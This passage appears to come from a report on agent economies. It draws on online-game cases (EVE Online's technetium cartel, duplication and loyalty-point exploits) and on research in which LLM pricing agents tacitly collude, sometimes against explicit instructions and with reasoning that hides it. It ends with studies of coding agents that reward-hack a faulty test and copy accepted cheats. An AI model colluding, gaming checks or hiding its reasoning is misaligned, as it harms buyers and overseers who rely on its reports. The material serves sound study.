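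- In October 2026 it paused the timer on every server after suspending new logins over a security flaw in the PHP programming language. Square Enix's *ハウジングの自動撤去カウンター再開のお知らせ(10/22)* announced that the demolition counter would start again, and GamesRadar+'s *Final Fantasy 14 lets players back into the MMO* gives the date as 26 October.

These pauses are fair to owners, but they keep idle plots off the market, for about thirteen months in the first case. An agent economy would need similar exceptions, because an outage at one model provider could stop thousands of agents at once, and their owners could lose everything subject to a timer.

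The operator can also create more of the scarce resource. *Final Fantasy XIV Director Sheds More Light on Plans to Give Houses* (Nelva, 2026) reports that the game's director, Naoki Yoshida, has about three options for greatly expanding housing. He worries that too many plots would leave neighbourhoods with vacancies. Private copies of a house and garden would avoid the land shortage, but no strangers would walk past and admire them. Some of the scarcity is therefore a design choice, and an operator should consider whether it needs that scarcity before it makes rules to ration the resource.

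### When holding is prudent saving

Like any business, an agent needs reserves, because without them a single late payment can make it fail. Suppose an agent spends $10 a day and its only customer pays $70 every week, but sometimes pays a week late. If the agent has $140 just after a payment, it can cover its spending for the two weeks until a late payment arrives. A balance of $5,000 would last 500 days without income, which is hard to justify unless the agent is saving for a large purchase.

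Whether holding a resource is harmful depends on whether it keeps others from getting that resource, and not just on the amount held. A large balance in dollars does not stop other agents from earning dollars, but even one unused reservation for the last available computer prevents another agent from using it. The agents in the Pokhara experiment kept nearly all of a cash gift, but they had little to buy, and their saving did not stop anyone else from getting money.

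A holder's behavior during a shortage also helps identify hoarding. A trader who stores goods when they are plentiful and sells them when they are scarce eases the shortage, while someone who keeps them even when others badly need them makes it worse. The players who bought up Ultima Online's magical ingredients did resell them, but only after gaining control of the supply, so they were cornering the market rather than hoarding.

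An operator can read balances and dates from a ledger, but not an agent's reason for holding. This is a good argument for charges over bans, since an agent with a real need can pay to keep its reserve and the operator doesn't have to judge its motives. The argument is weaker when owners differ greatly in wealth, because a charge that forces a poor agent to give up a sensible reserve may be trivial for a rich hoarder. Charging only for holdings above a free allowance that covers ordinary reserves would reduce this problem, if the operator could stop owners from claiming the allowance many times.

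### What agents might hoard

Agents cannot stockpile computing time, because an hour that a processor sits idle is lost. They can hoard only the right to future hours. The same applies to API quotas, which limit how many requests a service accepts from one customer in a given period. Names and payment tokens, however, can stay in an account for years.

| Resource | Does holding it leave others short? | Reasonable reserve | Rule that fits best |
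|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reservations | Yes, when capacity is tight | Expected peak demand | Let others use idle capacity |
| Names | Yes, because each is unique | Names in use or needed soon | Charge on the asking price |
| API quotas | Only if total capacity is limited | Demand on a busy day | Let unused requests expire |
| Payment tokens | Only if the supply is fixed | Costs until the next income | None for dollar tokens |

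An agent can get around a use-it-or-lose-it rule for reserved computing capacity by running pointless calculations to make a processor look busy. Airlines have flown nearly empty planes to avoid losing airport slots, and faking activity with software costs much less. A provider could instead rent out idle capacity for short periods and give the holder part of the income. The holder could reclaim the capacity at short notice, so it would still be protected against a sudden peak in demand.

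Owners of internet domain names typically pay a flat fee of around $10 a year, whatever price they ask for the name. A speculator with 1,000 names pays $10,000 a year, and if the asking price is $20,000 each, one sale every two years covers the fees. If the annual charge were 5% of the asking price, the speculator would owe $1 million a year and have to sell 50 names a year to break even. Most speculators would probably cut their prices or let names go.

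However, a compulsory sale would be dangerous when customers rely on a name. A rival could buy the name of a popular agent and receive payments meant for it. An operator could require long notice before a transfer, or exempt names in active use, though the exemption would again encourage holders to fake activity.

Unused requests under a quota usually expire, so agents can't accumulate them. But if a provider bases next month's quota on this month's use, agents still have a reason to send useless requests, as a department might spend its leftover budget in December. A small price per request would discourage this, while a larger free quota would make it worse.

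If an agent hoards dollar-backed tokens, the issuer can still create more when someone deposits dollars. A shortage is more likely with a special currency for agents, of the kind that Tomašev and colleagues suggest, if its designers fix the supply. Agents that saved most of their income could then drain it from circulation, as players once did with Ultima Online's gold. Prices might fall far enough for the remaining tokens to support the same trade, but debts and posted prices would not adjust automatically. An operator that can issue new tokens could replace the hoarded ones, but it would have to be careful, because the hoarders may later spend their tokens all at once.

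## Corners and cartels over scarce inputs

A corner is control of enough of one good's supply to set its price. Unlike a hoarder, a participant with a corner sells the good, but sells less of it at a higher price. This moves money from many buyers to one seller, or to a few sellers if several owners act together as a cartel. Players of online games have organised both corners and cartels. Language models that set prices for competing sellers have produced similar results without any agreement.

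### When a corner pays

A corner works best when a good comes from few sources, has no close substitute and keeps in storage, and when buyers cannot wait. Suppose shops supply 100 units of an ingredient each week at a fixed price of $10, and the number of units that buyers want at price P is

Q = 120 − 2P

At $10, they buy all 100 units. Now suppose that one group buys the whole supply for $1,000 and resells it. The group does best by charging $30, at which buyers take 60 units and pay $1,800. It makes $800 a week, even though 40 units stay in its warehouse. The profit shrinks quickly if one of the conditions fails:

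| Situation | Group's best price | Units it sells | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of supply | $30 | 60 | $800 |
| A substitute costs $14 | $14 | 92 | $288 |
| Outsiders hold a fifth of the supply | $25 | 50 | $450 |
| Outsiders hold half of the supply | $17.50 | 35 | $113 |
| Buyers can wait | $15 | 75 | $125 |

In the last row, demand falls faster as the price rises (Q = 150 − 5P), because some buyers put off their purchases.

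Outsiders gain more per unit from the high price than the group does. When they hold a fifth of the supply, they sell all of it at $25 and make $15 a unit, while the group makes less than $6 for each unit it bought. Storage lets the group gather the supply before raising the price, but the unsold stock grows every week and would push the price down if a member sold it. The group's profit also depends on shops not raising their price in response. If shops charged $18, buying everything would cost as much as the group could earn by reselling it.

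### The reagent corner in Ultima Online

In Ultima Online, every magic spell used up ingredients called reagents. Simpson reports that only computer-controlled shopkeepers sold them, which made them easier to corner. A group of players learned to buy up the reagents at every store, and set up secure warehouses and a scheme for dividing the stock. Some of the first people to try this worked for a rival game company.

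The corner amused a minority of players and annoyed the rest, who demanded that the operator, Origin Systems, stop "the Mafia". Origin could have responded without identifying anyone, by letting the shops sell any quantity at a set price. The group would then have had to keep buying without limit to maintain the corner. Under the game's original closed loop, however, hoarding elsewhere could have left the shops short of stock.

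### The technetium cartel in EVE Online

The best-known cartel in EVE Online controlled technetium, a mineral that players extracted from moons. Technetium became a bottleneck after an expansion in December 2009 changed the recipes for advanced components. The old recipes had depended heavily on two other rare minerals, and the new ones moved much of that demand to it. Most technetium moons were in the north of the game's map, where a few large alliances could hold them.

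EN24's *Moments in History* (2018), a retrospective from a news site for players, explains that every advanced ship and module required technetium. Alliances spent their technetium income on replacing members' lost ships, which made members more willing to fight. The income therefore helped pay for the fleets that protected the technetium supply, a form of runaway concentration.

Small fleets could interrupt the income by attacking the stations that mined the moons, which rarely destroyed a station but temporarily stopped it from mining. In April 2012 an alliance called Northern Coalition. (the full stop is part of its name) tried to take two technetium moons from allies of the CFC, a coalition led by the alliance Goonswarm. The CFC's diplomats then approached the other large blocs, and the result was the Organisation of Technetium Exporting Corporations (OTEC).

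The members held about 90% of the supply. They agreed to raise the price of technetium by selling less of it, and not to attack each other's technetium moons. They also defended those moons together to some extent. On 8 May, Goonswarm, Northern Coalition. and a third member, Pandemic Legion, assembled more than 700 players to protect one of Pandemic Legion's moons from an outside alliance. Pandemic Legion did not need the help, but outsiders could see that attacking one member might bring a response from several.

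Goonswarm also tried to increase demand for technetium. It funded Hulkageddon, an event that rewarded players for destroying Hulks, mining ships that contained technetium. Replacing the ships required more technetium. According to EN24, the campaign destroyed about 2 trillion ISK of property in two months. An attack on Jita, the game's main trading hub, destroyed another 540 billion ISK in one weekend.

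EN24 says that the supply cuts raised the price significantly but gives no figures. The attacks on ships happened at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the cartel's cuts and how much from the extra demand.

The earlier example shows why such a pact is hard to keep. Suppose a cartel owns mines that can produce 90 of the 100 units, at a cost of $10 each. The cartel does best by selling only 45 units, at $32.50. A member with a tenth of the cartel's capacity then sells 4.5 units and earns about $101 a week. If that member secretly sold all 9 units it could produce, the price would fall only to $30.25, and the member would earn about $182.

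OTEC's defence arrangement gave members another reason to stay, since a member that left might have had to protect its moons alone. But it could not prevent other quarrels, and EN24 blames the pact's decline on a growing dispute between Northern Coalition. and the CFC.

### How the operator changed the supply

CCP Games responded over several years by changing where moon minerals came from and how players obtained them. In 2012 it added a production route that used a more common mineral instead of technetium, at a lower yield. This capped technetium's price, like the $14 substitute in the example, because manufacturers could switch whenever technetium became too expensive.

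In 2013 CCP changed the recipes again. Technetium became much less important, and minerals found in other regions became more valuable. The CFC soon invaded and conquered Fountain, a region rich in those minerals. Even after the change, a powerful coalition could use its existing fleets to take the next valuable resource.

CCP changed how moon mining worked in EVE Online in 2017. Stations had previously extracted minerals automatically, but now players had to mine chunks of rock that a drill pulled from the moon. This limited how many moons an alliance could exploit, because each one took up its members' time. The same rule would restrain an owner of AI agents less, because the owner could assign more agents to the work.

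By 2020 CCP wanted to change the supply of minerals throughout the game, not just break up a cartel. EVE Online's *Moon Mineral Distribution* (2020) announced a three-phase plan to create a shortage and collect data, then redistribute the minerals, and finally build a system that adjusted supply automatically. As part of the shortage phase, CCP removed all 15 basic ores from moons. EVE Online's *Moon Mineral Distribution Update* added that refining moon ores would no longer yield basic minerals, except for Pyerite and Mexallon from the four cheapest kinds.

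CCP acknowledged that lower income from moon mining was harder on newcomers, who still had to pay for their facilities, than on existing owners, many of whom had already earned back the cost of theirs. A cut in future income can therefore protect those who got rich under the old rules.

The exception for Pyerite may also have contributed to a later shortage. After the Equinox expansion, players installed automated drills on many low-value and mid-value moons. These drills could not extract ordinary ores, so moon mining no longer supplied enough Pyerite and its price rose. CCP Okami, the game's design director, called this an unintended effect in *Equinox Mining Balance, Philosophy and Learnings* (2025) and announced that the drills' fuel costs would rise by about 35% and that another ore would yield about 5% more when refined.

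Stockpiles made the correction harder. CCP could not easily treat ore mined before a change differently from ore mined afterwards, so a better refining yield also increased the value of all the ore in storage. Players who read the announcement had 12 days' notice, so they could hold their ore and collect the gain. CCP Okami estimates that the real effect of a change usually takes about three months to appear, and that the economy may need six months to settle.

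### Would a ban have worked better?

A ban on OTEC would have been difficult to enforce. Every alliance was free to leave its technetium unsold and to choose whom it attacked. CCP would have had to prove that the members acted together, and they could have kept coordinating without a name or a written pact. A substitute lowered the maximum price any seller could charge, whether or not it belonged to a cartel.

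Widening supply was therefore probably a better choice than a ban, although we can't be sure from the record, because CCP never tried a ban and the cartel's members were already quarrelling when the substitute arrived. The later reforms also show that changing supply can have side effects elsewhere. A ban might work better against a single owner who has bought up a resource with a fixed supply, because the operator would not need to prove an agreement between owners.

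An operator cannot create more computing power by editing rules, as it can create a new mineral in a game. If a few firms control the processors that agents need, new supply may take years to build. Lee and colleagues suggest allocation limits or priority queues when well-resourced users' agents monopolise something scarce. These measures could prevent a corner while new supply is on its way, if the operator can tell which agents share an owner.

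### How agents keep prices high without an agreement

Most evidence on collusion among AI agents comes from experiments in which the agents act for competing firms. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents sold similar products and each set a price in each of 300 periods. After each period, they saw both prices but only their own sales and profit. They could leave themselves notes to read in later periods but could not communicate with each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

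The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, using GPT-4. One prompt repeated the importance of profit. The other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, and the prompt about profit brought the firms close to the profit of a monopoly. The researchers later tested a version that told agents to prefer earlier profits, and repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2:

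| | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, prompt about selling more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, same prompt plus a preference for earlier profits | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt about profit | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 |

The competitive benchmark is the one-period Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its price while the other's stays the same. The equilibrium price is above the cost of 1 because the products differ slightly.

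One reason for the high prices was a fear of price wars. When Fish and colleagues rewound their experiments and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent charged substantially more. This is good evidence of a causal effect, but fear of price wars is probably not the whole explanation, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned them. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) attributes cooperation in similar games largely to reasoning about fairness.

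An agent doesn't need a promise from its rival if it expects the rival to retaliate. With the demand in this experiment, two firms that both charge the monopoly price earn about 33.8 each per period. A firm that cuts its price to about 1.66 earns 41 for one period. If the rival responds by returning to the competitive price for good, both then earn 22.3. The price cut brings in about 7 once and costs more than 11 in every later period, so it pays only if

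value of next period's profit relative to this period's < (41 − 33.8) / (41 − 22.3) ≈ 0.39

An agent that changes its prices every minute has almost no reason to discount the next minute's profit that heavily. Fast trading and visible prices therefore make high prices easier to sustain, because a rival can detect and answer a price cut almost immediately. In the experiment, agents lowered their prices after a rival's cut and raised them again over several periods, though their response was less strict than the rule in this calculation.

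Older pricing programs can also learn to collude. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (Schildknecht, 2026) replicated a well-known 2020 study of Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. The programs again made 70% to 90% of the possible gain from competitive to monopoly profit. Unlike language models, they first needed long training on the pricing task.

### Dividing the market

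Firms can also avoid competing by selling different goods. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, tested this with Cournot competition, a model in which firms choose how much to produce and the total output determines the price. Two firms could each make two goods. The price of each good was

price = 100 − (total output / 2)

In the main setting, each firm could make one good for $40 a unit and the other for $50, while its rival had the opposite costs. These numbers give two benchmarks:

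| Per round | Firms compete | Each firm makes only its cheaper good |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each good | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price of each good | $63.33 | $70 |
| Profit per firm | $1,444 | $1,800 |
| Benefit to consumers, relative to competition | 1 | 0.67 |

The benefit to consumers is their consumer surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay.

Lin and colleagues ran 50-round games with six models, each paired with a copy of itself. In one GPT-4.1 run, the firms divided the market completely, and consumers received about 73% of the benefit they would have received under competition. Firms in the experiment did not re-enter a market after leaving it, although doing so would have been profitable at first. When the market is fully divided, a firm that starts making 20 units of its rival's good gains $200 in that round, but it loses $356 a round from then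 on if the rival retaliates and competition returns.

Many of the models divided the markets, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt consumers. Some specialisation is efficient when each firm can make a different product more cheaply. The prompt also told agents that making little or none of a product could be justified if this increased profit, so the idea of abandoning a market did not originate with them.

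### Testing enforced rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of market to compare enforced penalties for collusion with a written ban on it. It tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against each other, with 90 runs under each set of rules.

Under enforcement, a program checked for signs such as firms specialising unusually strongly or changing their output together. It issued a warning, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms that returned to normal competition could earn credits that reduced their fines. Each round, every agent received a notice about its status and how to recover.

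| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had little effect overall, and collusion between two GPT-5 Mini agents became worse. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings, but the agents did not always obey. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one penalty in 81 of the 90 runs.

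Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express the condition for deterrence as

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from collusion

In the divided market above, each firm earns an extra $356 a round by colluding. The lowest fine would be $630, or 35% of its $1,800 profit, so it would deter a firm only if the chance of being fined were at least 56%. If the fine took the whole profit, a 20% chance would be enough.

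The main weakness is that the program punished specialisation and market concentration, which were among the patterns the researchers used to measure collusion. Agents could have learned to make some of both goods while keeping total output low. The fall in profit does not show whether collusion decreased, because it includes the fines. A fairer test would measure the prices buyers paid, which the penalties did not target directly.

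Other tests suggest that no single kind of enforcement suits every model. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez compared passive logging, a request to revise a price, and a veto. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's price to the competitive level, while the request to revise worked best on DeepSeek-Chat V3. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three.

### When collusion breaks down

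Later experiments have narrowed the original findings more than they have contradicted them. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave DeepSeek-R1 agents a similar pricing task but varied how alike the agents were. They instructed patient agents to maximise long-term profit and impatient agents to maximise short-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
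|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion did not last with five sellers, which is encouraging for markets that anyone can enter. This result is less encouraging for scarce inputs, which often have only two or three suppliers. Using models of different sizes did not prevent collusion, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

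Keppo and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. In the Cournot experiment, a written ban failed with the same model. The two studies used different games and wording, so a ban that works in one market may not work in another.

In an open economy, a public ledger helps the operator find abuse, but it also lets each seller watch its rivals' prices. The operator could publish prices after a delay or show them only to buyers, though sellers could pose as buyers.

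### What this means for rules against agreements

Agents sometimes form ordinary cartels. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices, although nobody had told them to collude. Competition law can deal with this, since the messages are evidence of an agreement.

Cartel law is much harder to apply to agents that never communicate, because it generally prohibits agreements between competitors, not high prices as such. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) compares the problem to two petrol stations that silently match each other's prices, a long-standing gap in the law. In its experiments, agents kept prices high even when their instructions explicitly opposed collusion, and their written reasoning did not always show what they were doing.

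A merchant may take part in collusion without intending or noticing it. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered no. Regulators could not easily list forbidden instructions, because harmless-looking phrases changed prices in unexpected ways. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits, for example, made them write more about avoiding price wars.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* proposes that agents pass a behavioural test before they may make market decisions. Regulators would then not need to prove intent, but an agent can compete against its rivals in the test and still collude with a copy of itself later. Regulators would probably have to repeat the test with the agents that share a market.

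Competition authorities can also make collusion harder. Keppo and colleagues recommend restricting data exchange between competitors and checking whether a merger would give sellers the same pricing objectives. Another option is to add a seller that does not collude. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites research in which a single participant broke up algorithmic collusion with a no-regret strategy, one that does about as well over time as the best fixed price would have. An operator could run such a seller itself, much as Origin could have used its shopkeepers against the reagent corner, but only if it had its own supply of the scarce input.

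## Exploits that create wealth from nothing

An exploit is the use of a flaw in an economy's rules or code to gain value that the operator did not intend to give. Unlike a cartel, which takes money from buyers, an exploit can create new money or goods for its users. Some exploits are duplication bugs, which let a participant produce something without paying its intended cost. Others rely on a reward formula that works as written but pays for activity that participants can fake.

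### The starbase exploit in EVE Online

For about four years, players of EVE Online could produce some of the game's most valuable materials from nothing. They did it in starbases, stations that players owned and used to process minerals from moons. A reactor in the starbase turned a raw material from one storage silo into a more valuable material, which went into a second silo. CCP Lilith (2009), in *War makes thieves and peace hangs them*, traces the flaw to a shortcut that saved computing time:

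1. Each hour, the game checked that the reactor had enough raw material, deducted it, and marked the reactor as having produced.
2. An hour later, if the mark was there, the second silo received a batch of the finished material.
3. The game skipped any reactor with no silo feeding it, because the programmers assumed that such a reactor could never run.
4. If a player disconnected the first silo from a running reactor, the game stopped updating the mark, and the second silo kept receiving a batch every hour.

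Few players used the bug before 2007, probably because starbases were expensive to set up and run. Demand for advanced ships then pushed up the price of the materials, and the players who knew about the bug expanded their use of it. In December 2008 CCP Games found 232 reactors using the bug at 178 starbases. Seven corporations owned the reactors; one had 81 and another had three. Most of the reactors made ferrogel or fermionic condensates, which legitimate producers needed one or both of the game's two rarest moon minerals to make.

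CCP put the profit at about 6.7 trillion ISK after the cost of running the starbases, or up to 12 trillion including reactors that had stopped earlier. Three corporations made 88% of the 6.7 trillion. Two of the seven corporations put nearly everything they made back into more starbases, so each starbase helped pay for the next. This produced runaway concentration without requiring any skill at trading. Two others, including the largest, sold their proceeds to players for real money.

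Duplication lowered the price of ferrogel, so buyers had no reason to report it, whereas they complain when someone corners a market and raises prices. Demand was also growing, and the total quantity traded rose at much the same rate from 2005 to 2008, so the extra supply did not stand out. The effect became clear only after the news was out, when the Deimos, a cruiser that needed the materials, rose from about 85 million to 95 million ISK. Equipment that did not need them rose briefly and fell back. Speculators caused some of the rise, but the comparison suggests that the exploit had been holding prices down. Legitimate producers of the same materials had therefore been earning less for months.

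Players reported the bug twice in October 2005 and once in October 2007, but each time CCP staff treated it as a fault at one player's starbase. They closed one report because testers could not reproduce the problem. They correctly filed another as a possible exploit but did not investigate further. The report that finally exposed the bug waited five days in the queue (Svarthol, 2008, *Update regarding the Starbase exploit*).

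Once the programmers understood the flaw, they could find every active case with one database search for reactors that had output but no input. Staff then flew to all 178 starbases and destroyed them. CCP eventually banned 134 accounts, including some that had only moved the goods or laundered the money, and removed large warships, rare blueprints and ISK from the game. It also began to monitor individual market items automatically, having previously looked mainly at general trends. These measures did not repay the honest producers, and the cash that two of the corporations had received for their ISK was outside the game.

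### Duplicated gold in Ultima Online

The starbase exploit made a few players rich partly because they kept it secret. In the first months of Ultima Online, by contrast, players could clone gold and reagents, and Simpson reports that news of such bugs reached every subscriber within hours. The programmers learned of the cloning quickly but took a long time to fix it. About 100,000 players were looking for flaws, and often only one programmer knew the code well enough to repair them. Estimates of the resulting inflation range from a factor of hundreds of thousands to millions. Players gave up on gold and resorted to barter and charity.

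A small example shows why secrecy matters. Suppose ten players have 100 gold each, and anyone who knows about a bug can double their gold once a day for ten days. If the goods for sale stay the same and prices rise in proportion to the gold, the results are:

| Players who know | Total gold | Share of the richest player | Rise in prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 103,300 | 99% | 103-fold |
| All ten | 1,024,000 | 10% | 1,024-fold |

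A secret bug concentrates wealth, while a public one mostly destroys the currency's value. But even a public bug can concentrate some wealth, because the first players to learn of it can buy houses and castles before prices rise. Simpson saw more houses and castles on the worlds where duplication had taken place, but those worlds were also the oldest.

Removing the gold afterwards was much harder than creating it. With a tax ruled out, the designers had shopkeepers sell special armour at very high prices. This hardly reduced the gold supply and angered players who made armour for a living. An auction of red hair dye raised a lot of gold, but players queued for hours and guards had to break up fights, so the staff decided it was too much work to repeat.

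The inflation did limited harm to the game because gold bought little that players wanted except reagents, which they could also clone. Agents that paid for computing time in a duplicated currency would lack this protection.

### The loyalty-point exploit

In 2012 CCP changed the rewards in Factional Warfare, a part of EVE Online where players fight for one of the game's empires. Players now earned loyalty points for destroying an enemy's ship, and they could exchange the points for items in a special store. The number of points depended on the value of the ship and its cargo:

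points = recorded value of what was destroyed / 10,000

*Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox* (Aryth, 2012), a boastful account from the group that exploited the system, explains CCP's reasoning. A point was supposed to be worth about 1,000 ISK, so players who destroyed their own property would get back only a tenth of its value. That was true as long as the recorded value was close to the real one. But the game took recorded values from a rolling average of past purchase prices, according to CCP's *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012). A few purchases could change the average for a rarely traded item.

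The following loop uses invented numbers. Suppose the store sells a useless item for 10,000 ISK, and players have traded nine of them at that price during the averaging period. Purchases from the store do not count towards the average.

1. An owner buys one item from their own second account for 9.91 million ISK. The average of the ten trades is now 1 million ISK, and the money has not left the owner's hands.
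2. The owner buys 1,000 items from the store for 10 million ISK and loads them onto a cheap ship.
3. The second account, which has joined the opposing side, destroys the ship. The recorded loss is 1 billion ISK, which earns 100,000 points.
4. The owner exchanges the points for items that other players want, and sells these for 1,000 ISK per point. This brings in 100 million ISK.

Apart from fees and the cost of the ship, the owner has turned 10 million ISK into 100 million. Two more rounds of reinvesting everything would bring the total to 10 billion. Falling prices for the store's items would eventually slow the loop, but each point costs only 100 ISK to make, so the owner can keep going until points are worth 90% less to the players who earn them by fighting.

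The real group started less efficiently. According to Aryth, its points cost 1,390 ISK each at first, with help from a separate bug that counted surviving cargo as destroyed. After CCP fixed that bug, the group worked out how the averages behaved, drove up the recorded price of an unused item, and cut the cost to 81 ISK per point. By the game's formula, that cost implies a recorded price more than 120 times what the group paid for the item. The group also spent points on raising its side's status in the war, which halved the store's prices. Its existing points therefore made later ones more profitable, much like the wealth-attained advantage in the yard-sale model.

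Five players ran the scheme for about two weeks before reporting it. In Prima Games' *CCP: EVE Online Players Possibly the Craftiest in the World*, a CCP security administrator put the total in the low single-digit billions of loyalty points. Reports at the time valued the total at 5 trillion ISK, a figure CCP had not verified. CCP Navigator (2012) announced in *Recent exploit discovered with Factional Warfare Loyalty Points* that the company had corrected some average prices by hand and opened an investigation.

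CCP seized the players' points and store items, and said it would remove whatever they had gained and return the ISK they had put in. This fully reset the five players' positions but only partly reversed the effects on everyone else. Aryth describes flooding the market with implants from the store and causing other traders heavy losses, and CCP offered those traders no compensation in its announcement.

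The five players kept their accounts because they had reported the flaw. Engadget's *CCP addresses EVE faction warfare exploit, players punished* (2012) adds that market manipulation had always been legal in EVE Online, which blurred the line between legal play and exploitation. CCP gave the player who reported the flaw its usual reward, but warned that using it for two weeks before reporting it was not responsible disclosure. Leniency encourages players to report flaws, but if the worst outcome is losing the gains, players risk almost nothing by trying an exploit.

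### Rewards from a fixed pool

An operator can limit the damage by fixing the total reward in advance. LooksRare, a marketplace for NFTs (unique digital tokens, often attached to artworks), did this when it launched in January 2022. Every day it divided a set number of its own tokens among traders:

reward = daily pool × trader's volume / total volume

Traders quickly began selling NFTs back and forth between their own accounts, a practice known as wash trading. *A Game of NFTs* (2022) found $3.3 billion of it on LooksRare, or 85% of the marketplace's volume. Of 457 wash-trading operations that claimed rewards, 365 made a profit, totaling about $417 million. The rest lost about $311,000 in total.

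The fixed pool does make the incentive weaker as wash trading grows. Suppose the pool is worth $10,000 a day, honest traders trade $100,000, and the marketplace charges a 2% fee:

| Volume one wash trader adds | Reward | Fees | Profit | Left for honest traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $3,333 | $1,000 | $2,333 | $6,667 |
| $124,000 | $5,536 | $2,480 | $3,056 | $4,464 |
| $400,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

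The wash trader does best at a volume of about $124,000, where the trader already takes more than half the pool. The loyalty-point formula, by contrast, paid the same for the billionth point as for the first. A fixed pool prevents runaway inflation of the reward token but not concentration.

Higher fees deter wash trading only to a degree. Without wash trading, the honest traders in the example get back 10% of what they trade. A 10% fee would make wash trading unprofitable at any volume, but it would also cancel the honest traders' reward. *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) found signs that many traders kept exploiting LooksRare after it raised fees and limited daily rewards. An operator that rewarded AI agents for making payments would face the same problem, since Ling and colleagues showed how cheaply anyone can generate millions of payments on x402.

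### What lets an exploit grow

The loyalty-point exploit combined an unlimited faucet, a price that one party could move, and a way to convert the gains back into money. Each feature may call for a different remedy, and readers can use the invented loop to compare the remedies.

If the operator capped the faucet at 100,000 points a day, the owner in the example could still make up to 90 million ISK a day, but the gains would no longer multiply tenfold with every round. The cap would have to apply to each owner or to all participants together, not to each account.

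Correcting the price the game uses would stop the loop. If the game valued each item at the lower of its average price and the store's price, 1,000 items would earn 1,000 points, worth 1 million ISK, and the owner would lose 9 million. For goods without a store price, the operator could use the median of recent trades. One purchase at an absurd price cannot move a median much, but ten would outnumber the nine honest trades in the example. A reliable price therefore also needs a minimum number of trades between unrelated owners.

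The operator could also let points buy only items that players cannot resell. Cheaters could then gain status or better equipment, but they could not turn their points into money. The restriction would also make points less attractive to honest players. A milder option is to delay the use of newly earned points. With a 30-day delay, CCP could have cancelled the points in the 2012 case before the group spent any.

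Duplication bugs do not need a manipulated price. The starbase reactors, for example, produced valuable goods directly. A cap on total output would have limited that exploit too, but the developers had no reason to cap reactors they thought could not run.

### How cheating spreads among agents

An exploit that one AI agent discovers can spread to others if they read each other's work. The best evidence concerns reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. An agent could honestly submit that code anyway or report the fault, or it could break its instructions and cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer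 the test required.

Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Some agents worked alone, while others could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agents' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat after review by an AI that rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

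The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But the effect of acceptance is clear, because Vaid also showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Rejecting the cheat helped, but the example remained, so agents could still copy the method.

Vaid then placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%. Timing mattered in a separate team experiment. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

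Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. But the gap almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

These were programming tasks without money at stake, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern with other models and other hacks. The older Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of hack in up to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 almost never did until it received feedback on failed attempts.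 An operator therefore cannot assume a model's record on one kind of cheating will hold for another.

Hu and colleagues also derived a condition for when a rare hack becomes more common. Suppose each agent reads k earlier submissions that passed. Let θ be the chance that it submits a hack when exactly one of those is a hack, and u its chance of passing honestly when none is. The hack spreads if

R = kθ / u > 1

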